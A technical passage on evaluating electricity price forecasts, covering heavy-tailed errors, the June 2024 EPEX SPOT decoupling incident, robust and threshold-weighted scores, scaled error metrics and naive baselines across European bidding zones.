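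Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) explain in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* that the expected value of $|e|^p$ is finite when $p$ is below the index $a$ and infinite when $p$ is above it. Squaring the errors halves the index, because $e^2$ exceeds $x$ exactly when $|e|$ exceeds $\sqrt{x}$, which has a probability of about $C\,x^{-a/2}$. So MAE has a finite expected value if $a$ is above 1, and MSE only if $a$ is above 2. An ordinary confidence interval relies on the variance of the averaged quantity, so it needs $a$ above 2 for MAE and above 4 for MSE.

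If squared errors have an infinite expected value, you can still average a year of them, but the average never settles as you add more hours, because another extreme hour eventually pushes it up again. Even when the expected value is finite, the average can take a long time to approach it. If errors have a tail index of 3, their squares have an index of 1.5, and the typical gap between the average and the expected value shrinks with the cube root of the number of hours instead of the square root. Halving the gap then takes eight times as much data instead of four times.

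Suppose the errors follow an exact power law from some minimum upwards, which statisticians call a Pareto distribution. In the long run, the worst fraction $q$ of hours then accounts for a share $q^{1-1/a}$ of the total absolute error and $q^{1-2/a}$ of the total squared error. For the worst 1%, which is 88 hours in a year, that gives:

| Tail index of errors | Share of absolute error | Share of squared error |
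|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |
| 2.4 | 7% | 46% |

At index 3, the nine worst hours of the year account for about 1% of the absolute error and 10% of the squared error.

### How heavy the tails are

Estimates vary a lot between markets, and even within one. In *Predictability of price movements in deregulated electricity markets*, Uritskaya and Uritsky (2015) fitted power laws to several years of hourly prices in Alberta, Ontario and Mid-Columbia (Mid-C), a hydropower-rich trading hub in the north-western United States. In *Renewables intermittency versus power (in)flexibility*, Huisman, Kyritsis and Stet (2018) took daily averages of German day-ahead prices from 2010 to mid-2015 and estimated the high and low tails separately for calm and windy days. In *Extreme changes in prices of electricity futures*, Huisman and Kilic (2011) studied daily price changes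 in German contracts for a full year's supply. They also quote a range for exchange rates from earlier work.

| Price | Tail index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, hourly, above $200 | 1.3 | Uritskaya and Uritsky |
| Ontario, hourly, above $200 | 3.5 | Uritskaya and Uritsky |
| Mid-C, hourly | 4.3 | Uritskaya and Uritsky |
| Germany, high prices on calm days | 3.4 | Huisman and colleagues |
| Germany, low prices on windy days | 2.4 | Huisman and colleagues |
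| Germany, low off-peak prices on windy days | 1.6 | Huisman and colleagues |
| German year-ahead contracts, daily changes | 1.8 to 6.6 | Huisman and Kilic |
| Exchange rates, changes | 3 to 5 | Huisman and Kilic |
| Emerging-market exchange rates | 1 to 2 | Frederiksen and colleagues |

Uritskaya and Uritsky conclude that the mean and standard deviation are stable in all three of their markets. For Alberta, that conclusion relies on a tail index of about 2.1, fitted to prices below $200. But a tail index is supposed to describe the most extreme prices, and their own estimate for those is 1.3, which is too low for a standard deviation to exist.

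The German figures are rough as well. Each depends on a few dozen days, and the 2.4 becomes 2.9 if the tail includes the most extreme 20% of observations instead of 10%. Other work on German prices from 2015 to 2019 points to a similar range. *Ensemble Forecasting for Intraday Electricity Prices* (2020) reports that changes in intraday prices may have an index below 4. In *Complexity and Persistence of Price Time Series*, Han, Hilger and colleagues (2021) compared two families of heavy-tailed distributions on day-ahead and intraday prices, and the family that can have a finite variance fitted better than the one that cannot. An index between 2 and 4 is a fair working assumption for Germany. Under that assumption, the MSE has an expected value, but the usual confidence interval around it is not justified.

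A power law may also understate the largest price changes. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, fitted a power law to the larger price changes in Germany and New South Wales from 2007 to 2009 and checked whether the very largest fit it too. German afternoon spikes did, but Australian daytime spikes were significantly larger than the power law predicts.

Electricity prices can't have infinite variance, because exchanges limit bids, but those limits can be far above typical prices. According to *Extremal Dependence in Australian Electricity Markets* (2022), the cap in Australia's national market was up to A$14,200 per megawatt-hour, while median prices were around A$40. Over nine years, Tasmania's 157,776 half-hourly prices had a mean of A$53.78, a standard deviation of A$97.24 and a maximum of A$12,400.26. If someone had forecast the mean for every half-hour, the highest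 price alone would have accounted for a tenth of their total squared error.

All these estimates describe prices or price changes. Frederiksen and colleagues point out that forecast errors are heavy-tailed too unless the forecasts capture the extremes. Day-ahead forecasts often miss them.

### A day with two prices

On 26 June 2024, Germany's day-ahead electricity price reached €2,325.83 per MWh, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Electricity market in the second quarter of 2024* (2024). Normally a single calculation, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), sets prices across most of Europe and uses the power lines between countries to send cheap electricity to places where it is expensive. EPEX SPOT's *Update on Market Incident of 25 June 2024* (2024) reports that a software upgrade disabled the exchange's auction system at 10:08 on 25 June. EPEX SPOT still could not submit its order book by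 the 13:05 deadline. SDAC's *report on the partial decoupling incident of June 25, 2024* (2024) explains that missing the deadline split the market. EPEX SPOT then held its own auctions for Germany, France and several neighbours without any cross-border capacity.

Two smaller exchanges, EXAA and Nord Pool, had no such problems, and SMARD published their German prices instead, so the highest German price in its figures for that quarter is €235.52. The same hour therefore has two genuine prices at least €2,090 apart, and a model's error for it depends on which file the evaluator downloaded. That day's prices may also have affected the annual average. EEX (2026), the group that owns EPEX SPOT, gives €79.57 for 2024 and SMARD gives €78.51, yet both give €89.32 for 2025. If EEX's figures used prices about €390 higher than SMARD's over those 24 hours, that would be enough to explain the 2024 gap.

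EPEX SPOT (2024) confirmed that it had calculated the prices correctly from the orders it received, so the high price was not a data error. Participants traded about 1.27 million megawatt-hours at the day's prices across central western Europe.

In a hypothetical comparison, model A is better than model B on both measures over a year of 8,760 ordinary hours. One extreme hour follows, with a price of €2,300, for which A forecast €100 and B forecast €200.

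| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, ordinary year | **12.00** | 12.50 |
| MSE, ordinary year | **400** | 420 |
| Absolute error in the extra hour | 2,200 | 2,100 |
| Squared error in the extra hour | 4,840,000 | 4,410,000 |
| MAE, all 8,761 hours | **12.25** | 12.74 |
| MSE, all 8,761 hours | 952 | **923** |

That hour accounts for 2% of A's total absolute error and 58% of its total squared error. A still has the lower MAE, but B now has the lower MSE.

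### Why differences are steadier than levels

Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the two forecasts and $y$ for the price. The difference between the two absolute errors can never exceed the gap between the forecasts:

$$\big|\,|y-x_A|-|y-x_B|\,\big| \le |x_A-x_B|$$

The forecasts for the extra hour were €100 apart, so that hour could change the gap between their total absolute errors by at most €100, however high the price. A's lead during the ordinary year averaged half a euro an hour, or €4,380 in total, so it would take at least 44 such hours to overturn it.

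For squared errors the difference is

$$(y-x_A)^2-(y-x_B)^2 = 2\,(x_B-x_A)\left(y-\frac{x_A+x_B}{2}\right)$$

This difference in squared error has no upper limit, but it grows linearly with the price, not with its square. In the example, it is $200\,(y-150)$ at a price of $y$. A's lead in squared error was 175,200, so any price above €1,026 would overturn it. The German peak of €994.19 on 3 December 2026 would have fallen just short.

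Differences between models are therefore steadier than each model's own average error under both metrics. The extra hour raised A's MSE by 552 but changed the difference between the models by only 49. If the forecasts themselves stay moderate, the difference in squared errors has the same tail index as the price, $a$, rather than the $a/2$ of the squared errors themselves. An ordinary confidence interval for the difference then requires $a > 2$ rather than $a > 4$. If a model occasionally forecasts €3,000, the problem returns because the gap between the forecasts also becomes heavy-tailed. Significance tests fail when the difference has infinite variance. In simulations by Frederiksen and colleagues, a standard test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate as high as 70%.

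The steadiness of MAE is also a drawback, because it can give a model little credit for forecasting an extreme price correctly. If B had forecast the €2,300 price exactly, its MAE would have been 12.50, still worse than A's 12.25.

B's win on MSE reflects a real advantage in that hour. A buyer offered a fixed price of €150 would have accepted with B's forecast, saving €2,150 per megawatt-hour, and declined with A's. But the price spike came from a failed software upgrade that neither model could have predicted, and B may simply forecast higher on summer evenings. It makes sense to publish the ranking with and without the few most extreme hours. If the ranking reverses, the test has not settled which model has the lower expected squared error.

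A few extreme prices can also decide a comparison of pinball loss at extreme levels, though less visibly. Suppose one model gives €300 as its 99% quantile and another gives €400. In every hour when the price stays below both, the lower forecast's loss is exactly €1 smaller. In an hour when the price is above both, its loss is €99 larger. Which model scores better therefore depends on how many of those rare hours the test period contains. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves a general version of this and concludes that the effective sample size is the number of times the outcome exceeds a forecast. For well-calibrated 99% quantiles, that is about 88 times in a year of 8,760 hours. In a year with few spikes, the less cautious model will score better.

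### Deleting, capping and transforming

Deleting the outliers, the most obvious remedy, changes which forecast scores best. In the earlier example of an evening with a 95% chance of €50 and a 5% chance of €1,000, the best forecast under squared error is the mean, €97.50. If the evaluator drops every price above €500, the best forecast falls to €50, the one that led the buyer to turn down the €80 offer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by what happened afterwards is enough to bias an evaluation.

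An evaluator can safely exclude hours for reasons that don't depend on the price, such as a typing error in the data. The evaluator can also decide in advance to leave out days when the coupled auction fails, because forecasters were predicting the result of that auction, not an emergency one. That rule has to remove every such day, including those with ordinary prices. A trader who held a position at EPEX SPOT on 26 June 2024 would have good reason to keep the day in.

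A gentler remedy is Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold $k$ set by the evaluator, it is

$$S(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y)^2 & \text{if } |x-y| \le k \\ k\,|x-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 & \text{if } |x-y| > k \end{cases}$$

Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperatures. The bureau judged that the public would rather have five misses of 1°C than four perfect forecasts and a miss of 4°C. It also judged that a miss of 9°C is hardly worse than one of 8°C, so that a 9°C miss followed by a perfect forecast beats misses of 8°C and 4°C. Neither MAE nor MSE agrees with both judgements, but Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C does:

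| Misses (°C) | MAE | MSE | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 9, 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
| 8, 4 | 6 | 40 | 13.5 |

Huber loss rewards forecasts of the Huber mean, which lies between the median and the mean and does not depend on how heavy the tail is. This makes scores more stable but discards information about extreme prices that an electricity buyer needs. For the €50-or-€1,000 evening with a threshold of €100, the Huber mean is about €55. Reaching the true mean of €97.50 would take a threshold above €900, at which point the loss is the same as squared error. Taggart shows that Huber loss fits decisions in which a contract caps both profits and losses. This can apply to a factory whose supplier bears all costs beyond a certain price, but not to a buyer exposed to the full market price.

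Transforming prices before scoring has a similar effect, and it can also make a small miss near zero count almost as much as a large miss on a spike. Under the inverse hyperbolic sine, forecasting €200 for a price of €2,300 gives an error of 2.44, and forecasting €5 for a price of zero gives 2.31. Dividing all prices by a typical spread first, say €30, reduces the error near zero to 0.17 and leaves the error on the spike at 2.44. But the best forecast under squared error on this scale is still only about €59 for the evening whose mean is €97.50. Transformations are useful for fitting models to spiky data, but the evaluator should convert the forecasts back into euros before scoring them.

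### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the extremes is misleading, even if the extremes matter most. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why with a small simulation.

The outcome is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster can see, and noise, which nobody can. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and the noise has twice the variance of the signal, so that the outcome has variance 1. The perfect forecaster reports the signal. The unconditional forecaster ignores it and always reports zero. The extremist sees the signal and adds 2.5 to it every time, which is absurdly high. Lerch and colleagues scored 10,000 cases, first all of them and then only those in which the outcome exceeded 1.64, the top 5%:

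| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MSE, all cases | MAE, top 5% | MSE, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.64** | **0.67** | 1.35 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 0.99 | 2.04 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 6.96 | **1.16** | **1.61** |

The extremist scores better on the extreme cases. An outcome is usually extreme because a high signal coincides with high noise, and forecasters can't predict the noise. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which looks far too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which happens to be slightly closer. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, in which a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster if people examine the forecasts only after disasters.

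This is even easier with electricity prices. If an evaluator scores only the evenings when the price exceeded €500, a forecaster who predicts €1,000 every evening will have predicted every spike. The simulation also shows that the dilemma fades when the signal is strong, but price spikes are mostly unanticipated, which is when the dilemma is worst.

An evaluator can safely select hours using information that was available beforehand. For example, they can score all hours in which the grid operators' forecasts implied a residual load above 50 GW, or all hours in which either model predicted more than €300. The sample then includes false alarms as well as spikes.

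### Threshold-weighted scores

The remedy that Lerch and colleagues recommend applies to forecasts of the whole predictive distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast probability $F(z)$ of a price at or below $z$ with what happened, at every price level $z$. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster cannot improve it on average by misreporting her distribution. Multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome destroys that property, because the best report then becomes the distribution that would apply if the extreme event were already certain. The threshold-weighted version puts the weight on the price level instead:

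$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Setting $w(z)$ to 1 above a threshold and 0 below it restricts attention to high prices while every hour still counts.

In the €50-or-€1,000 example, with a threshold of €500, a forecaster who gives the spike a probability $p$ scores $500p^2$ when the price is €50 and $500(1-p)^2$ when it is €1,000. Forecasting the true 5% probability gives an expected score of 23.75, compared with 25 for ruling out the spike and 475 for predicting it with certainty. Being able to tell the calm evenings, with an 8% risk, from the windy ones, with 2%, lowers this to 23.3. That knowledge did not improve the MAE. In the simulation of Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted score also ranks the perfect forecaster first, with 0.018 against 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

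Those narrow gaps at the top are a reason for caution, because focusing on the tail discards most of the evidence. In several of their experiments, tests using weighted scores were no better at identifying the right forecaster than tests using ordinary scores. A threshold-weighted score is useful when the user cares only about high prices, but it does not get more information out of a short test.

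Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for point forecasts. The elementary scores of Ehm and colleagues supply one, though, and Taggart also mentions consistent scores that emphasise extremes. Adding up a buyer's regret only over fixed-price offers above a threshold $r$, and doubling it, gives

$$S_r(x,y) = \begin{cases} \max(y-r,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \le r \\ (y-x)^2 & \text{if } x > r \text{ and } y > r \\ (x-y)^2-(r-y)^2 & \text{if } x > r \text{ and } y \le r \end{cases}$$

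This is ordinary squared error when both numbers are above the threshold, and it penalizes false alarms when only the forecast is above it. With a threshold of €500, always forecasting €1,000 gives an expected score of 665,000 on the two-outcome evening, while forecasting the mean gives 12,500. Models A and B tie on the €2,300 hour because neither forecast would have led anyone to accept an offer above €500.

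### The case against point forecasts

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities, and track records built on them, are a poor basis for managing extreme risk. They were writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, partly in response to a paper by John Ioannidis and co-authors on the failure of pandemic forecasts.

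A sample average is a poor estimate of the true mean when a few observations dominate it and the largest may not have happened yet. According to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), quantities with an index of 1 or less are not predictable because they have no finite mean. With an index between 1 and 2, a reliable average may need more observations than anyone has. The survey also cites a rule of thumb from Taleb that variables with an index of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice. On the estimates above, that rule would cover Alberta's high prices and Germany's low prices on windy days, but not Germany's high prices on calm days.

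Part of the dispute concerned whether the tails of pandemics are as heavy as Taleb and Cirillo had estimated from 72 historical epidemics. Ioannidis and co-authors objected that the sample was selected for extremes, since it consisted of the most noticed outbreaks in history. That objection doesn't apply to electricity prices, because exchanges record every hour, whether or not prices are extreme.

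Other replies are stronger for prices. Price limits guarantee that a mean exists, although the Tasmanian half-hour shows that this helps little in a sample of ordinary length. A day-ahead forecast also starts from today's weather and plant outages, so the distribution of prices for one evening can be much narrower than the distribution of all prices in a decade. Most importantly, the argument is strongest against claims about the level of an average error, such as a promise that next year's MSE will be 400. It is much weaker against the claim that one model has a lower MAE than another, because the two models' absolute errors in any hour can differ by no more than the gap between their forecasts.

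The critique matters more to some users than to others. A battery operator who trades every day can absorb a bad forecast and needs an estimate of the mean to plan. According to the Australian study, a retailer that buys at the market price and sells at a fixed tariff can lose a year's profit in a few hours. That retailer needs a forecast of how likely those hours are and how high prices could go, and no score for a single-number forecast, however robust, can replace it.

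## Comparing errors across markets and years

An MAE of €12 can come from a good forecast or a useless one, depending on how much prices moved. *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting* tested one type of regression in 39 bidding zones, the areas within which a single wholesale price applies, from October 2023 to September 2025. Its MAE was almost the same in Germany (€12.47) as in Sardinia (€12.45). But a naive forecast, which repeats an earlier price, had an MAE of €27.37 in Germany and €16.51 in Sardinia. The regression therefore cut the naive error by more than half in Germany and by about a quarter in Sardinia.

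Forecast errors can differ as much between years as between markets. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tested an ensemble of small neural networks on German prices around the energy crisis. The ensemble's MAE was €5.94 from January to August 2021, €24.31 from then until mid-January 2023 and €11.51 over the following year, even though the networks were updated daily with new prices. In the earlier, calmer years that Lago and colleagues used, their best German forecast had an MAE of €3.44. Their figures imply that copying last week's prices gave an MAE of about €9, so a model with an MAE of €12 would have been less accurate than copying in those years.

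To compare errors across markets or years, evaluators divide them by a measure of scale, usually the price itself or the error of a naive forecast.

### Dividing by the price

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual price. The symmetric version (sMAPE) divides it by the average size of the price and the forecast:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|} \qquad \text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{2\,|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{|y_i|+|\hat{y}_i|}$$

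Here are both on the five invented hours from the first section:

| Hour | Price (€/MWh) | Forecast (€/MWh) | Percentage error | Symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2pm | −10 | 0 | 100% | 200% |
| 4–5pm | 40 | 50 | 25% | 22% |
| 6–7pm | 110 | 100 | 9% | 10% |
| 8–9pm | 400 | 200 | 50% | 67% |
| 10–11pm | 100 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | | **39%** | **62%** |

The €10 miss at lunchtime adds twice as much to MAPE as the €200 miss during the spike, and three times as much to sMAPE. If the lunchtime price had been −€0.10 and the forecast €9.90, the miss would still have been €10, but the percentage error for that hour would have been 10,000% and the MAPE about 2,019%. MAPE is undefined if any price is zero.

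MAPE can mislead on real prices too. In Lago and colleagues' German test, the ensemble of neural networks had a MAPE of 96% and the LEAR ensemble 114%, although both had only about 40% of the naive forecast's error. Forecasting €0 for every hour gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, because each error is then as large as the price. By MAPE, the LEAR ensemble was worse than forecasting zero throughout the two-year test. In Belgium, a LEAR model trained on about four years of data had the lowest MAPE of eight individual models but ranked sixth on MAE.

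Percentage errors also lose their meaning once prices can be negative, because zero is then just another price. Adding a €50 charge to every price and every forecast leaves the errors in euros unchanged but changes the percentage errors.

Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) caps each hour's error at 200%, so errors can't explode. Lago and colleagues object that sMAPE has an undefined mean and infinite variance, but the cap rules this out for the version they use. But whenever the price and the forecast have opposite signs, the error is exactly 200%, however large the miss. If the price is −€1, forecasts of €1 and €500 get the same score. German prices are below zero often enough for this to affect many hours.

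Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) penalises under-forecasts more than over-forecasts of the same size. For a price of €100, a forecast of €150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of €50 has one of 67%. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) rejects sMAPE for this reason and because no standard summary of the predictive distribution minimises it. A forecaster who wants a good sMAPE therefore can't simply report her mean or median.

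Some software uses another version, which *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) lists for products that sell only occasionally. It divides by the sum of the actual value and the forecast, without taking absolute values. This makes no difference for sales, which are never negative. But if the price is −€10 and the forecast is €8, the error is −1,800%, which makes the average look better. The same paper warns against leaving out periods with zero demand to keep percentages finite, because the remaining periods don't reflect the forecast's true errors. Leaving out hours with prices near zero would have the same effect.

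### Dividing by a naive forecast's error

The relative MAE (rMAE) divides the model's error by the error of a naive forecast over the same test hours:

$$\text{rMAE} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} |y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{\sum_{i \in \text{test}} |y_i-\hat{y}_i^{\text{naive}}|}$$

A relative MAE of 0.5 means that the model's error is half that of the naive forecast. A value above 1 means that copying the earlier price would have been more accurate. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) also starts with the model's MAE on the test hours but divides it by the average naive error in the training data.

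The two agree if prices are equally volatile in both periods. Suppose a model always has half the error of the naive forecast, and volatility quadruples or falls to a quarter between training and test:

| Training period, then test period | Naive MAE, training | Naive MAE, test | Model MAE, test | rMAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, then calm | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Calm, then volatile | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
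| Volatile, then calm | 40 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the naive forecast has a MASE of 4 and the model has a MASE of 2.00, so the relative MAE is again 0.5. A reader who saw only the 2.00 would think the model was twice as bad as copying earlier prices. Jumps of this size do occur, as when the German networks' own error quadrupled between the first eight months of 2021 and the crisis that followed.

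MASE can even reverse the ranking of models in a single market, because models often train on different periods. Say model A trains on the last eight weeks, when the naive error averaged €40, and model B on the last four years, when it averaged €12. If their test MAEs are €20 and €18, their MASEs are 0.5 and 1.5, so A appears three times better although it is less accurate. Lago and colleagues add that an ensemble of models with different training periods has no single training set, so its MASE can't be computed.

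MASE also depends on the horizon of the naive forecast. In its basic form, it divides the model's error by the error of a one-step-ahead naive forecast, which for hourly prices means copying the previous hour. A day-ahead bidder can't do that, since the auction sets all of tomorrow's prices at once. Neighbouring hours usually have similar prices, so this denominator tends to be small and a good day-ahead forecast can get a MASE above 1. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that MASEs from tests with different horizons are not comparable, and recommends a naive forecast with the same horizon as the model.

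MASE is useful when training and test periods are similar. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability* relies on it alone to compare monthly series of very different sizes. Its denominator comes from a long history, so a few quiet test days cannot make it tiny. Relative MAE is more sensitive to quiet days. If a model misses by €6 on a day when the naive forecast misses by €2, and by €20 on a day when it misses by €40, the average of the two daily ratios is 1.75. Dividing the total errors instead gives 26/42, or 0.62. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) adds up the errors before dividing for this reason.

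EnergyBench is a public benchmark that has forecast next-day prices, wind and solar output, and demand since October 2026, and now covers six European zones. Its first results show that relative error depends on the days in the test. The model Timestral had an average relative MAE of 0.51 over its 18 days and 0.44 over the last nine of them. Dividing by the naive error removes much of the effect of volatility, but a fair comparison still requires testing models on the same days.

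### Yesterday's price or last week's

Three naive forecasts are common for electricity prices: the price at the same hour a day earlier, the price at the same hour a week earlier, and a mixture that uses the day-earlier price from Tuesday to Friday and the week-earlier price from Saturday to Monday. The mixture avoids forecasting a Saturday from a Friday or a Monday from a Sunday. Lago and colleagues prefer the week-earlier price because it is simple and captures the weekly pattern.

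The choice of baseline can double a model's apparent skill. Over EnergyBench's first 32 days, a LightGBM model (a method that combines many decision trees) that used only past prices had a relative MAE of 0.473 against last week's price, while yesterday's price scored 0.476. The model had about half the error of last week's price but was barely more accurate than copying the last auction. Chronos-2, a foundation model (one pretrained on many datasets and applied to a new series with little or no further training), also had weather forecasts, yet its relative MAE rose from 0.23 to about 0.48 when measured against yesterday's price instead. For demand, by contrast, yesterday's value has almost twice the error of last week's, because demand follows the working week.

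As Lago and colleagues point out, the choice of naive forecast doesn't affect how models rank within one market, because every model's MAE is divided by the same number. It does affect comparisons of relative MAE between studies. *Electricity Price Forecasting* reports a German MAE of €11.66 and a relative MAE of 0.32 for 2023 and 2024. *Networked Spatial Effects* reports an MAE of €12.47, only 7% higher, but a relative MAE of 0.46. Both describe the same mixed naive forecast, but its MAE, the denominator, works out at about €36 in the first study and €27 in the second. Their test periods overlap only partly, and copying earlier prices may have produced larger errors in 2023.

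An evaluator should therefore publish the naive forecast's MAE in euros next to the ratio, so that readers can see which part of the ratio changed. If there is room for only one ratio, the evaluator should use the naive forecast with the lower error, since users can get that forecast for free.

### Averaging over several markets

A raw average of MAEs mostly reflects the most volatile markets. In *Networked Spatial Effects*, the best regression had an MAE of €27.51 in Estonia and €5.96 in northern Norway. Reducing the Estonian error by 10% would lower the average as much as reducing the Norwegian one by 46%.

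Averaging relative errors solves this, but the kind of average matters. The arithmetic mean adds up the ratios and divides by their number. The geometric mean multiplies $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root. These are two invented models in three markets:

| Market | Naive MAE | MAE, A | MAE, B | rMAE, A | rMAE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 25 | 15 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
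| Volatile | 50 | 30 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic mean | | **17** | 22 | **0.60** | 0.62 |
| Geometric mean | | | | 0.60 | **0.56** |

A has the lower raw average error only because of the volatile market. B's error in the calm market is half of A's, but that lowers its raw average by just €1. For relative errors, A has the lower arithmetic mean and B the lower geometric mean, because halving one error and doubling another cancel out in the geometric mean.

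A more serious weakness of the arithmetic mean is that the choice of naive forecast can change the order of the models. Suppose the naive errors in the table come from last week's price, and that using yesterday's price instead would cut the error in the calm market from €10 to €5 and leave the other two unchanged. In the calm market, A's relative error would then be 1.2 and B's 0.6. The arithmetic means would become 0.80 for A and 0.72 for B, so B would now rank ahead of A, although neither model's forecasts had changed. The geometric means would become 0.76 and 0.70, with B still 7% ahead. Changing the naive forecast multiplies every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

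Genov and colleagues use the geometric mean for their tables, partly because it penalises a model that fails on one series. The arithmetic mean penalises such a failure more, as B's near-failure in the volatile market shows. The geometric mean is a good choice for judging which model forecasts better in general. A company that trades known volumes in the three markets should instead weight the errors in euros by those volumes. *Networked Spatial Effects* similarly weights its zones by demand, which gives an average MAE of €13.33 against €23.15 for the naive forecast.

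### Which European zones are hard to forecast

The widest recent comparison, Semmelmann's *On European Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, covers 31 bidding zones from January 2025 to March 2026. It uses XGBoost, another method based on decision trees. Relative MAE was lowest in Denmark, Finland and Germany, at 0.57 to 0.61. In Switzerland and the Nordic zones that rely on hydropower, it was 1.36 to 1.65, meaning the model's errors were much larger than those from copying an earlier price.

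Those zones are not impossible to forecast. The regressions in *Networked Spatial Effects* beat the naive forecast in all 39 zones, including Switzerland and all five Norwegian ones:

| Zone, Oct 2023–Sep 2025 | Naive MAE | Model MAE | Relative MAE | Relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27.37 | 12.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Western Denmark | 30.37 | 14.97 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Finland | 36.42 | 21.94 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
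| Switzerland | 15.42 | 10.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Northern Norway | 8.21 | 5.96 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Sardinia | 16.51 | 12.45 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The two studies used different models and mostly different months, and a difference in naive forecasts could explain part of the gap. Both found that models improve most on naive forecasts where wind and solar power are plentiful. Prices there swing with the weather, so a weather forecast predicts them better than yesterday's price does. Weather inputs account for 69% of total input importance in Semmelmann's models.

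The owner of a hydropower reservoir, by contrast, can hold water back for a more expensive day, so prices in hydropower zones depend heavily on the value of stored water, which usually changes slowly. Yesterday's price already reflects much of that value, and Semmelmann concludes that models for these zones need to include the reservoirs explicitly. A high relative error there doesn't mean that forecasts miss by a lot. The regression's relative error was much higher in northern Norway than in Germany, but its error in euros was less than half as large. Genov and colleagues likewise note that the ratios in their own benchmark don't measure how hard a series is to forecast.

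Volatility alone doesn't explain why errors differ between markets. *Deep Learning for Cross-Border Electricity Price Forecasting* cites a study of 19 European zones in which a market's volatility did not always predict how well models performed. Connections to neighbours matter too. Semmelmann found that data from neighbouring zones helped a lot in Portugal, Bulgaria and Hungary and very little in the core of central Europe. *Networked Spatial Effects* reports a similar contrast between Portugal, where such data lowered the MAE by 16%, and Germany, where the reduction was 5%. But the MAE also fell by 18% in Austria and the Netherlands, which doesn't fit Semmelmann's pattern. Small zones next to large ones may benefit from their neighbours' data wherever they are.

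Semmelmann found no systematic loss of accuracy after the move from hourly to quarter-hourly prices in October 2025, and the zones that had been hard to forecast were still hard to forecast.

The choice between absolute and squared error can still change which zones look hard to forecast. Finland looks easier than Sardinia on relative MAE (0.60 against 0.75) but harder on relative RMSE (0.76 against 0.69), which divides the model's RMSE by the naive forecast's. The Finnish model improved on the naive forecast much more in ordinary hours than in extreme ones, and a buyer exposed to Finnish price spikes would learn that only from relative RMSE.

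## Running the test under real trading conditions

An MAE of €12 matters only if someone could have made the forecasts before the auction. Most published errors come from backtests, in which a researcher steps through several years of stored data and imitates what a forecaster would have done each morning. The stored data contain numbers that nobody had at the time, and any model that uses them will look better than it is. Researchers call this leakage or look-ahead. To avoid it, the researcher first lists what a forecaster knew at gate closure and uses those numbers as they stood then. The researcher then re-estimates the model as time passes, forecasts every day of a long period, and tests whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance.

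### What a bidder knows at noon

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) sets deadlines for publishing market data. For an auction that closes at noon, they work out as follows:

| Data | Latest publication | What a forecaster can count on at 11:30am |
|---|---|---|
| Today's day-ahead prices | An hour after yesterday's gate closure | All of them |
| Forecast of tomorrow's demand | 10am today, with later updates | The morning version |
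| Actual wind and solar output | An hour after production, with later corrections | Output until about 10:30am, in preliminary form |
| Output of individual large plants | Five days after production | Nothing from the last five days |
| Forecast of tomorrow's wind and solar output | 6pm today | Nothing |

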